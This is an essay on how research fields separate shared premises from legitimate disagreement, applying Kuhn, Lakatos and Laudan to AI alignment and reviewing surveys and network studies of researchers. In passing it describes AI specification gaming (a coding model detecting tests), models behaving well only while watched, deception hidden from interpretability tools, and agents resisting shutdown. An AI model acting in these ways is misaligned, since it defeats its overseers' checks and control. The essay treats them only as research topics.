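# How research fields separate shared foundations from legitimate disagreement

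## What a research field shares, and where AI alignment stands

Members of a research field take some statements for granted and argue about others. A chemist who submits a paper on a new catalyst does not have to defend the existence of atoms, and a referee who demanded this would look foolish. The referee may still dispute the proposed reaction mechanism, and both remain competent chemists whoever turns out to be right. A shared foundation of a field is a premise, definition, method or standard that members may rely on without arguing for it each time. A disagreement is legitimate when researchers can take either side and colleagues will still review, fund and answer them as competent members of the field.

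In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value, it is hard to tell shared foundations from legitimate disagreement. Suppose a conference sends a reviewer a paper whose author assumes that an advanced AI system will be an agent with one stable goal, and correctly proves that such an agent will resist shutdown under certain conditions. The reviewer, who trains language models, thinks the assumption is false because these models behave differently from one context to the next, and sees no reason to expect a single goal behind that behavior. If the assumption is an error as basic as denying that atoms exist, the reviewer should reject the paper even though the proof is correct. If it is an assumption that a competent colleague may hold, the reviewer has to judge the theorem on the author's terms and save the objection for a reply.

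Teachers face the same choice when they write syllabuses, as do funders, hiring committees, the moderators of research forums and the panels that write official reports. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how much a field must share before it can make progress, and three of them, Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan, would give the reviewer different advice.

### Kuhn: the case for commitment

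Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, called what scientists share a "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Critics complained that he used the word in many senses, and he later offered "disciplinary matrix" for the broad sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, the matrix has four parts. Symbolic generalisations are laws in their most basic form, such as Newton's F = ma. Models are beliefs about which objects and phenomena exist. Values are the standards by which members judge the quality of research. Exemplars are solved problems that students work through and later imitate.

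Exemplars matter most in this account. A good one suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and members of the field judge new solutions by their similarity to it. Kuhn thought that no set of rules could replace this judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives the example of Newton's theory of gravity. Many people in the seventeenth century objected that the theory gave no mechanism for gravity's action at a distance, whereas Descartes had at least proposed whirling vortices. Once Newton's theory had become the exemplar, physicists did not hold the lack of a mechanism against Coulomb's law of electrostatic attraction, and they counted its resemblance to Newton's equation in its favour. The objection had lost its standing even though nobody had supplied the missing mechanism. We should expect any line between error and permitted difference to move in this way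 too.

In his 1959 essay "The Essential Tension", Kuhn described a tension between the desire for innovation and the conservatism that he thought most scientists need. He held that a field makes steady progress only while its members are strongly committed to shared theories, instruments and values, and that scientific training has to instil this commitment. Scientists who have stopped arguing about fundamentals can work on puzzles they have a fair chance of solving. Meanwhile, they do not test the guiding theory, and when a result contradicts it, they ignore the anomaly or explain it away if they can. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of science, thought one reproducible anomaly was enough to refute a theory. Kuhn thought a field enters a crisis, and its foundations become open to revision, only after it accumulates anomalies that stop people working, for example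 by casting doubt on an instrument everybody uses.

In a mature field, a reviewer could therefore justify rejecting a paper for contradicting the field's basic theory. Some of the rejected papers will turn out to be right, but accepting that loss lets researchers get puzzles solved in ordinary years.

Even a mature field has room for disagreement. Kuhn listed five values that scientists share when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, these values do not determine the choice. Two physicists may both value simplicity, but one may mean few kinds of entity and the other tidy equations. They may also agree on the meaning but disagree about how simple a given theory is, or rank simplicity and accuracy differently when the two conflict. Scientists who weigh these values differently still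 share them, so a referee would be wrong to treat a different weighting as incompetence.

Kuhn thought that before a field has a matrix, it consists of competing schools with different procedures, theories and even metaphysics. The schools spend so much effort arguing over fundamentals that they make little collective progress. This period ends when one school solves some of the shared problems so impressively that people leave the others to join it. In accepting the solution, they also come to agree on the theory, instruments and language that went into it. Nothing in Kuhn's account suggests that a committee could end the period by agreeing on definitions before such a success.

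### Lakatos: when stubbornness is reasonable

Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian philosopher who worked in London, thought that Kuhn had exaggerated how often one paradigm has a field to itself, and that rivals usually coexist. He called these rivals research programmes, and he thought the shared foundation lay within each programme rather than across the whole field.

A research programme is a sequence of theories with the same hard core, a set of central claims that its members have decided not to give up. In Newtonian mechanics the hard core is the three laws of motion plus the law of gravitation. By themselves these tell an astronomer nothing about what will appear in tonight's sky. For that the astronomer needs auxiliary hypotheses about the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. Write H for the hard core, A for the auxiliary hypotheses and O for an observation that they jointly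 predict. When the prediction fails, the astronomer can reason as follows:

(H ∧ A) → O, and not O; therefore not (H ∧ A).

It follows only that H and A are not both true, and logic alone doesn't show which to reject. If a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers can abandon the law of gravitation, or keep it and look for an unseen body pulling the planet off course. Lakatos thought the second course entirely reasonable. He called the auxiliary hypotheses a "protective belt" because scientists adjust or replace them to preserve the core, and every programme includes hints about how to do this.

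Such adjustments could become an excuse for stubbornness, so Lakatos judged a programme by what they yield, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). A programme is progressive if each new theory in the sequence predicts facts that nobody expected and some of the predictions come true. Halley used Newton's theory to work out the path of a comet from part of its orbit, and the comet came back when and where he had predicted. A programme is degenerating if its new theories predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrial country, and they devised explanations when neither happened.

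The premise in the reviewer's paper looks very much like part of a hard core. "Advanced AI systems will have stable goals" yields few predictions without auxiliary claims about how training produces goals and which systems count as advanced. If someone points to a language model with no stable goal, the author can answer that the model is not advanced enough. On Lakatos's view, that answer is fair, at least the first time. The reviewer should then ask what people who start from this premise have predicted that others did not, and whether any of those predictions have come true.

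Lakatos set no limit on how long the author may go on giving that answer, and his critics saw this at once. Paul Feyerabend argued that if funders cut off degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, but if the label has no consequences, it is hard to tell Lakatos's method from having no rules at all. Lakatos answered that he was offering appraisal, not advice, and that a scientist may stick with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, so long as the scientist admits its poor record. But he went on to advise that journal editors should generally refuse papers from people who merely restate such a programme or patch it with verbal adjustments, and that research foundations should refuse them money. He granted that these decisions call for judgement and that there must be a way to appeal them.

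A verdict from Lakatos's own school shows how such a policy can go wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining differences in average IQ between groups by their environments was degenerating, at least compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, a gap that heredity could not explain. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's verdict in 1974 would have withdrawn its money from the programme that later took the lead. The case does not refute Lakatos, who always said that programmes can recover, but it is a good reason to keep the appeal open and be slow to cut off funds.

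### Laudan: at which level is the dispute?

Kuhn and Lakatos both describe what scientists hold fixed. In *Science and Values* (1984), the American philosopher Larry Laudan asked how scientists settle their disagreements. He started from a picture that many earlier philosophers had accepted, which has three levels, from lowest to highest: factual claims (including theories), methods, and aims. In this picture, scientists settle a dispute at one level by appealing to what they agree on at the level above.

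Suppose two alignment researchers have a factual dispute over whether a certain training method makes a language model less deceptive. If both accept the same test, they can run it, and one of them will have to concede. If one trusts the model's answers and the other wants evidence from inside the network, they also disagree about method, and they can ask which test better serves an aim they share. For example, if both want to catch a model that behaves well only while people are watching, the model's answers alone are weak evidence, and the researcher who trusts them may give way. But suppose one wants safer products this year and the other wants a theory that will hold for far more capable systems. In the traditional picture, they cannot resolve this disagreement, because there is no level above aims to appeal to.

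Lugg (1986), in *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?*, sets out two objections Laudan had to this picture. Laudan thought it too optimistic about resolving disputes over theories and methods. Shared methods often leave more than one theory standing, and shared aims often permit more than one method, so agreeing on methods may not settle a dispute over theories, and agreeing on aims may not settle one over methods. He also thought it too pessimistic about disputes over aims, because people can argue about aims rationally. They can show that an aim is unattainable, or that it conflicts with the values implicit in work its defenders admire. For example, a researcher who will accept nothing short of proof that an AI system can never do harm can be criticized for having an unattainable aim, and one who says that only proofs count but relies on experiments can be criticized for having an aim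 that conflicts with the values implicit in that work.

In Laudan's own model, theories, methods and aims adjust to one another, and none of them comes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, he also rejected Kuhn's claim, which Kuhn made only sometimes, that all three change together. A large change in one can leave the others intact. If Laudan was right, two people who disagree about something basic can usually still find something they agree on.

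Lugg doubts that scientists work like this. He argues that they seldom move up a level, and instead narrow their disagreements gradually by attacking the weak points in each other's positions and borrowing the strong ones. Laudan's own history supports Lugg. The followers of Newton and Descartes disagreed about theories, methods and goals all at once, and on Laudan's telling the Cartesian camp had largely faded by the 1740s as its members came to recognise the difficulties in their own views, not because of a neutral appeal to shared aims. Lugg also finds a mistake in Laudan's argument. The facts may limit which methods and aims are sensible, but limiting an aim doesn't justify it, so the new model keeps more of the old hierarchy than Laudan admits. Lugg is probably right about how scientists behave, though he counts no cases. The levels are still useful for finding out what a disagreement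 is about, whether or not anyone resolves it by moving up a level.

Laudan's earlier distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it may be more useful to the reviewer than the levels. Accepting a theory means treating it as the best available, judged by all the problems it has solved, while pursuing it means thinking it worth working on because people who work on it are now solving problems at a good rate. A reviewer who doesn't accept that advanced systems will have stable goals can still judge that somebody should work out what follows if they do. The standard for pursuit is hard to apply in a young field, where researchers have yet to agree on which problems count, let alone which ones they have solved. But it does allow a reviewer to think a claim is false without concluding that nobody should publish it.

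### AI alignment and its research groups

Alignment researchers disagree about what exactly needs aligning, and to what. Engineers build a modern AI system by choosing a measure of success and adjusting the system until it scores well, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. The practical difficulty is that a system can score well without doing what its makers meant. A coding model rewarded for passing tests, for example, may write code that detects the tests and does nothing else useful. Researchers call this specification gaming. In goal misgeneralisation, the measure is sound, but the system learns a different goal that happens to fit the measure during training, and it pursues that goal when conditions change. Many alignment researchers fear that faults like these, in systems much more capable than people, could lead to catastrophe, including human extinction.

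The oldest group of researchers, which started before deep learning took off, works on agent foundations. It tries to describe mathematically what an agent is, what it means to have a goal, and how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The theorem about shutdown would fit within this group's work.

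The reviewer would be more comfortable with what Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, named prosaic alignment. Researchers in this group assume that very capable AI will come from methods much like the present ones, with no new theory of intelligence, so they experiment on existing systems. Much of the work began in safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. These teams study specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, train language models to be honest and harmless, and look for ways to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of neural networks, sometimes one neuron at a time, to find out what they compute. A smaller group draws on neuroscience and evolutionary biology to study how humans acquire their values.

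Most alignment researchers also belong to the wider AI safety community, which focuses on loss of control and catastrophic risk. AI ethics is a separate community, concerned with present social harms and fairness.

### Is alignment "pre-paradigmatic", and should that change?

Researchers often describe alignment as pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, explains the word in Kuhn's terms as meaning that alignment has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Dovetail adds that people nonetheless generally agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm.

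The description holds up fairly well against Kuhn's four parts. The whole field shares no law or equation the way mechanics shares F = ma. The groups also start from different models, with one picturing an ideal reasoner and another a trained network with whatever habits training has left in it. Their values differ in emphasis, since some put more weight on proof and others on experiment. Each group also has its own exemplars. A good candidate in agent foundations is logical induction, which sets a standard for reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts and gives an algorithm that meets it. An interpretability researcher may admire the result and still find nothing in it to imitate in their own work. The shutdown paper's author and reviewer are in this position. The reviewer may even have misread the premise because they lacked concepts the author takes for granted, a gap known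 as inferential distance.

However, the term "pre-paradigmatic" may be misleading for alignment. Kuhn was writing about physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy he did not think that the social sciences or the humanities develop in the same pattern. Alignment is not a natural science either. Its researchers are trying to solve a practical problem about machines that people are still inventing, and part of the problem is what people value. The term also implies that a paradigm will arrive, and some researchers prefer "non-paradigmatic" because they suspect that one never will.

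Others want to speed up alignment's move to a single paradigm, and the alignment researcher Adam Shimi has argued against them. Shimi agrees that a single paradigm has its appeal. In computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires, a trained reader can place a new paper without knowing who wrote it, because the result is of a familiar kind, such as a lower bound or an algorithm, and readers know what such results are for. Readers of a new alignment paper tend to guess its school of thought from the author's name. But Shimi sees only two simple ways to force alignment into a single paradigm, and rejects both.

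One way to give AI alignment a paradigm is to build it around a fundamental abstraction, such as agency, in the hope that whoever fully understood the abstraction would find alignment easy. Shimi agrees that this work is valuable. But a field's first paradigm is usually poorly suited to the questions that later generations consider fundamental, and replacing it takes decades at best. If very capable AI may arrive sooner than that, it would be reckless to put all the field's effort into this approach. The other way is to fix the terms of the problem, by settling which AI systems are in question and what good behaviour means, and to have everyone work within those terms. This would give researchers a well-defined puzzle immediately, but it would also stop them from examining the terms. Nobody knows enough yet to choose those terms, so the field might solve the wrong problem.

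Shimi would keep several paradigms and make clear how they fit together. He starts from a deliberately vague sentence, "Make AIs well-behaved". Some research clarifies what "AIs" will be, some clarifies what "well-behaved" means, and some proposes solutions. Any proposed solution assumes partial answers to the first two questions. Logical induction, for example, assumes that the AI is an agent inside the world it reasons about, and that behaving well includes handling mathematical uncertainty sensibly. Shimi asks authors to state such assumptions openly. He concedes that many papers fall into more than one of these three categories, and that some basic research fits none of them.

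One critic replied that this was itself an attempt to give alignment a paradigm, though a loose one, and that researchers were already fairly good at not relying entirely on a single approach. Shimi accepted the first point. The remaining dispute is about how tight the common framework should be. Lakatos's history supports Shimi's position, since successful sciences have usually had rival programmes. The argument from time is less secure because it depends on a forecast about AI, and because someone who thinks only a deep theory of agency could work will want to concentrate on that theory even more when time is short.

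The request to authors still applies either way, and it would help the reviewer. The shutdown paper could state on its first page that it uses "AIs" to mean agents with one stable goal and "well-behaved" to mean willing to be shut down. The reviewer could then check whether the theorem follows, say openly that they doubt only the first assumption, and leave the editor to find out how many others in the field share that doubt.

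## Measuring what researchers already agree on

An editor who wants to know how many alignment researchers doubt the shutdown paper's first assumption could ask them, look at whom they cite and write papers with, or give several of them the same papers and compare their verdicts. Each method yields a percentage that looks like a level of agreement but is hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would have produced.

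### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers is run by AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies where AI is heading. Katja Grace has led it four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the October 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they invited. They asked some respondents how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Of the 1,321 people who answered this wording, half said 5% or less. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers.

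A newer survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey sent to 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints in the summer of 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the survey, while the analysed responses come from about 4% of those invited. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the researchers sorted the free-text answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% gave answers in a separate category, alignment and control. On another question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

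O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They also criticise Grace's question for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ideas of what a risk is. That criticism is reasonable, but the two results are compatible because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The question behind the 3% asked for one top worry, so the answers can't show how many researchers take any particular risk seriously. An earlier survey by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, is more informative here. The largest group of the 2,352 AI scientists surveyed, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

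Even a large majority does not make a premise a shared foundation. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Researchers would not call the remaining quarter incompetent, and a paper that assumed either view would still have to argue for it. Questions about beliefs and worries are a first step, but to find out whether a premise is a shared foundation, a survey would also have to include a question such as "Would you reject a paper for denying this?"

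### What alignment researchers think their colleagues think

Alignment researchers are a much smaller population, and nobody has a complete list of them. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, recruited about 125 of them through posts on two online forums, offering a $40 charity donation for each participant. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents rated statements beginning "I think" and later rated the same statements beginning "I think the alignment community as a whole believes". The survey is worth remembering for this second set of ratings, although its forecasts are now out of date.

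Respondents were good at predicting which research their colleagues found promising, correctly ranking evaluations and interpretability first and theoretical work last. They were much worse at predicting opinions on broader questions. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but thought their colleagues did. Most rejected the idea that alignment research and advancing AI capabilities are mutually exclusive, but thought the community accepted it. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they thought others were.

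These respondents underestimated how many people shared their view, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. AE Studio describes the results as a false-consensus effect, but that term usually means overestimating how many people share your view. The mistake could matter a great deal in peer review. Suppose a reviewer has no objection to alignment work that might also speed up AI capabilities, but believes that the field disapproves of it and rejects such a paper for that reason. Other researchers then take the rejection as further evidence of disapproval, and the field could end up enforcing a rule that most of its members do not believe in.

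The survey does not show that this has happened. It may not even show that researchers misjudged their field, because AE Studio compared the 125 respondents' predictions with the respondents' own opinions. If the respondents were unusually relaxed about capabilities research, their predictions about everyone else may have been right.

A 2026 survey shows how much results can depend on who answers. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, put a set of statements to a panel of 14 researchers and then to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes across 15 polls. Votes ran from −5 for strong disagreement to +5 for strong agreement. On the forum, 84% of voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools that interpretability researchers use, while the panel averaged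 +0.4. On the statement that work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important at the margin than work on existential risk, the forum averaged −1.2 and the panel +1.2.

The panel's answers don't establish that experts favour s-risk work and amateurs do not. The 14 members' answers to that question had a standard deviation of 3.2, which gives a standard error of about 0.9, so a different 14 people could easily have averaged zero. CaML also warns that its panel was probably more interested in s-risks and animal welfare than alignment researchers usually are.

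### Citation networks and settled facts

Researchers' citations are evidence of what they take for granted. In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, the sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010) used this evidence to work out when a scientific community had come to treat a claim as a fact. They built on the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that a settled finding is a black box, something people use without looking inside. While scientists dispute a claim, their papers tend to form camps that mostly cite their own side. Once the dispute ends, researchers on all sides tend to cite the same work, and the citation network divides less clearly into camps.

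To measure this, an analyst first collects the papers on a question and links each to the papers it cites. An algorithm then looks for communities, meaning clusters of papers with more links among themselves than to the rest. The last step is to calculate the network's modularity:

modularity = share of links inside communities − share expected if links fell at random

Modularity is the share of citations that stay inside communities of papers minus the share that random linking would put there. If those shares are 80% and 50%, the modularity is 0.3. A decline in modularity over the years suggests that a consensus is forming. Shwed and Bearman studied claims that scientists now regard as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, and found that divisions between communities mattered less as consensus formed. An analyst can use this method without being an expert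 on smoking or coffee, which helps when the available experts are parties to the dispute.

*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman's later reply to critics, described three patterns a literature can follow. Climate research follows a spiral, in which recent answers quickly raise new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s followed a cycle, returning to the same questions. Research on autism and vaccines shows a flat pattern, because the scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. An editor could learn from the vaccine case that a field may keep publishing about a question for years after its members have stopped disagreeing about it.

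Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method does not separate positive citations from negative ones, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it on alignment. Two schools that attack each other in every paper will look united because they cite each other so often, and two schools that ignore each other will look divided even if they would agree on everything once they talked.

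### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted only joint papers, though some people who cite the study describe it as a study of citations. They chose co-authorship because it is a clear sign of active collaboration, and they acknowledge that it misses how people influence each other through reading.

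Their main result concerns homophily, the share of ties that link members of the same group. They report that 83.1% of co-authorships are between people in the same group. For comparison, take the authors with at least two papers who published only on safety (1,233) or only on ethics (1,003), and suppose these 2,236 people chose co-authors from among themselves at random. The chance that both members of a pair would come from the same group is

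(1,233 / 2,236)² + (1,003 / 2,236)² ≈ 0.304 + 0.201 = 0.505

Random mixing would produce about 50%, so we should compare 83% with that rather than with zero. The separation is still large, roughly two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation.

Some of that separation comes from the labels. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper together automatically makes two people more alike. A safety-only author and an ethics-only author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have given at least one of them a different label. Any ties across the divide must involve some of the 2,328 "mixed" authors, who matched both keyword lists and make up 51% of everyone with two or more papers. This undercuts the claim that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one side. The mixed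 label is not very reliable either, since "transparency" is on both lists. But if half of these authors have used both vocabularies, the two communities overlap more than the 83% figure suggests.

The study's other well-known result is that a few people connect the two communities. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute over 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. They calculated how many of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups pass through the best-connected authors. They then repeated the calculation on two kinds of randomised network. In one, they kept the ties and shuffled the safety and ethics labels. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties and randomised whom the ties went to.

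| Share of safety–ethics paths through the best-connected authors | Observed | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the labels makes "safety" and "ethics" meaningless, yet the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the paths. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from the co-authorship network as a whole, in which a few prolific people link everyone else. The remaining 1.7 percentage points are statistically significant but small. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections extremely fragile and say that removing the best-connected authors does far more damage than in the randomised networks. Their figures for the top 5% show the reverse, with the observed share staying above the share in both randomised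 networks. For the top 1%, the observed share is 13.2% after 50 removals, against 14.1% with shuffled labels, and after 100 removals it is zero in all three networks.

They also counted the co-authorship steps between researchers. A chain of at most five steps links 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, so the two groups are somewhat separated. But such a chain links an even smaller share of pairs within ethics, 15.0%. At seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the within-group average is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

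Roytburg and Miller provide good evidence that the two communities seldom write papers together, and weak evidence that their connection depends on an unusually small number of people. Specialists mostly write with people in their own specialty, so we cannot tell whether 83% is high for neighbouring parts of AI research without running the same analysis on another pair of specialties, such as computer vision and language processing.

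### Giving researchers the same proposals

People who disagree in surveys may still recognise the same work as good. Kuhn would expect this of scientists trained on the same exemplars, and Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came close to testing it in *TASTE*. To learn whether AI models can judge safety research, they first had to find out how far human researchers agree.

Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of the ten read the proposals for each question and scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig's team measured agreement by checking one researcher's preference between two proposals against the scores given by the other pair.

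Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time. When the researcher reported strong confidence, however, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgments, keeping only pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs.

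Two researchers would agree on about 77% of pairs if they saw the same clear difference in 54 out of every 100 and guessed in the rest. They would agree on those 54 and on about half of the other 46. By the same calculation, the original 53% corresponds to a clear difference in only 6 pairs out of 100. The 77% is imprecise because Baig and colleagues could check only 85 of the pairs. That gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the true margin is probably wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

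Safety researchers agree 77% of the time about what is worth doing only when one of them is confident and sees a large difference between proposals. Across all the proposals, they hardly agree at all. This is less bad than it sounds, because the proposals all came from one model and several rounds of filtering had removed the weaker ones. Referees in any field would find it hard to rank work of such similar quality.

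Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix these mistakes. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, much like Kuhn's physicists, who share a list of values but rank them differently. If these proportions hold elsewhere, much of the apparent disagreement in peer review is error, but more of it is legitimate.

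The models did worse than the people. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the expert labels 60% of the time, and the others did not clearly beat chance, even though they had the researchers' written scoring guide. This result fits Kuhn's view that no set of rules can replace judgment learned from examples. More mundane explanations are also possible, since the models often changed their preferences when the order of the proposals changed, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it.

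### How these measurements go wrong

The most common error is to treat survey respondents as if they represented the whole field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from Grace's survey. Before the event, their mean estimate of existential risk from AI was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in Grace's survey. Changes in the wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who attend such an event are usually already interested in the risk.

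Self-selection can also distort a large survey. When AI Impacts published its 2023 results, one reader objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey. The reader granted that the surveyors had tried to limit this bias and had found no sign of it in individual questions. If, for example, 20% of a field is worried and worried people are twice as likely to respond, they would make up about a third of the respondents, however large the sample.

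Survey invitations can reduce self-selection by leaving out the specific topic. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers about whether AI systems could have experiences, but the invitation mentioned only AI in general. The response rate was 6.2%, though the specific topic could not have led anyone to ignore the invitation. When a study deliberately recruits experts, readers should check who they are. Of the 272 AI risk experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company. Their ranking of risks may be well informed, but it comes from people who chose to work on AI risk.

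Respondents can also read the same question differently. CaML's forum voters were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Those who agreed tended to mean that such suffering gets little attention given the stakes, while those who disagreed tended to mean that it gets plenty compared with what most people would give it, so both could be right. One reader told CaML that he did not know how to answer the polls because his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. This risk is greater when a survey compares two communities that use a word differently. Safety and ethics researchers might both agree that "alignment" is important, even if the safety researchers mean control and the ethics researchers mean justice.

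Network studies can lead to a different mistake, treating separation between research communities as disagreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* examines two decades of papers in two HIV/AIDS journals and links those that cite the same sources. Modularity rose over the period, meaning that the research communities became more separate. Specialisation would produce the same trend even if researchers disagreed no more than before. Modularity also dropped sharply when the journals started to label articles by discipline, a change that is unlikely to have settled any scientific questions.

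The shutdown paper's author and its reviewer belong to groups that may seldom write papers together, but the editor can't tell from that alone whether the groups disagree. The editor would learn more by showing people in both groups the paper's sentence about stable goals and asking whether they believe it and, separately, whether they would reject a paper for assuming it.

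## Deciding which premises every researcher must know or accept

Suppose the editor asks researchers both questions and finds that forty per cent doubt that advanced AI systems will have stable goals, but almost all can explain why some colleagues expect it. The field could require its members to understand the argument for stable goals, and the shutdown paper's author and reviewer would both be in good standing. If it also required them to believe the conclusion, the reviewer would no longer count as competent.

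### Knowing an argument and believing it

Researchers must know a premise if they cannot follow or fairly judge their colleagues' work without it. A reviewer, for example, should be able to explain why a capable system might end up with one stable goal, and how someone who believes this would explain language models that behave differently from one context to the next. If researchers must accept a premise, they also have to treat it as true, and an editor can reject a paper that denies it but offers no new evidence.

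Requiring acceptance costs a field much more variety. Suppose a field requires its members to accept five premises, and 80% of competent applicants accept each one. If their opinions on the five are unrelated, the share who accept all of them is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If opinions on each premise were independent, a field that required researchers to accept every premise would turn away two-thirds of its competent applicants, even though a large majority accepted each one. Opinions on related premises usually go together, so the actual loss would be smaller, but still at least 20%. A field that requires only knowledge of the premises loses the people who can't or won't learn the arguments, whether or not they agree with them.

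Even when students only have to know a premise, teaching it takes up hours in a syllabus, and students who hear a strong argument for it without the best objection may well come away believing it. A teacher who doesn't want to press students to accept the premise should therefore teach the best objection in the same week.

### Popper and Kuhn on dogmatism

"The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (Kuhn, 1963) argues that firm shared beliefs also help scientists notice when something is wrong, because a small deviation troubles only someone who expected a precise result.

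Popper answered in "Normal Science and Its Dangers" (1970). He agreed that Kuhn had described real scientists, but he pitied them. He thought they had been badly taught, learning techniques without asking why the techniques worked, and that their attitude endangered science. Yet he did not want scientists to drop a theory at the first objection, because people who give in that quickly never discover how much the theory can explain.

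Popper's concession supports the shutdown paper's author more than it supports a strict reviewer. Stubbornly defending a theory is informative only if critics are there to test it, so the author may keep defending the stable-goals premise, but a reviewer who rejected every doubter would remove the critics. Kuhn's argument goes further and supports commitment across a whole field, but he was describing fields that already had a paradigm. Alignment has none, so Kuhn's argument gives its reviewers little reason to demand belief in any one school's premises.

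### A procedure for sorting premises

Every field still needs a few required beliefs, or its referees would have to take every denial of the basics seriously. Someone choosing these beliefs can work through five steps.

1. Write the premise as a sentence that somebody could deny, and make clear how strong it is. "AI systems can deceive their developers" needs one good example, while "AI systems will deceive their developers" needs far more.
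2. Ask whether researchers can follow and judge their colleagues' work without understanding the premise. If they can't, they must know it.
3. Ask whether the premise states a fact or expresses a value. Evidence alone cannot oblige anyone to accept a value.
4. If it states a fact, ask how strong and how independent the evidence is, and whether competent people who use the field's own methods still reject the premise.
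5. If the evidence is strong and no competent objection remains unanswered, ask how much other work depends on the premise and how much time researchers would lose by arguing for it in every paper. If they would lose little, there is no point in requiring belief.

Researchers are required to accept a premise only if it passes all of these steps. Other premises stay open to legitimate disagreement, even those that every researcher must know.

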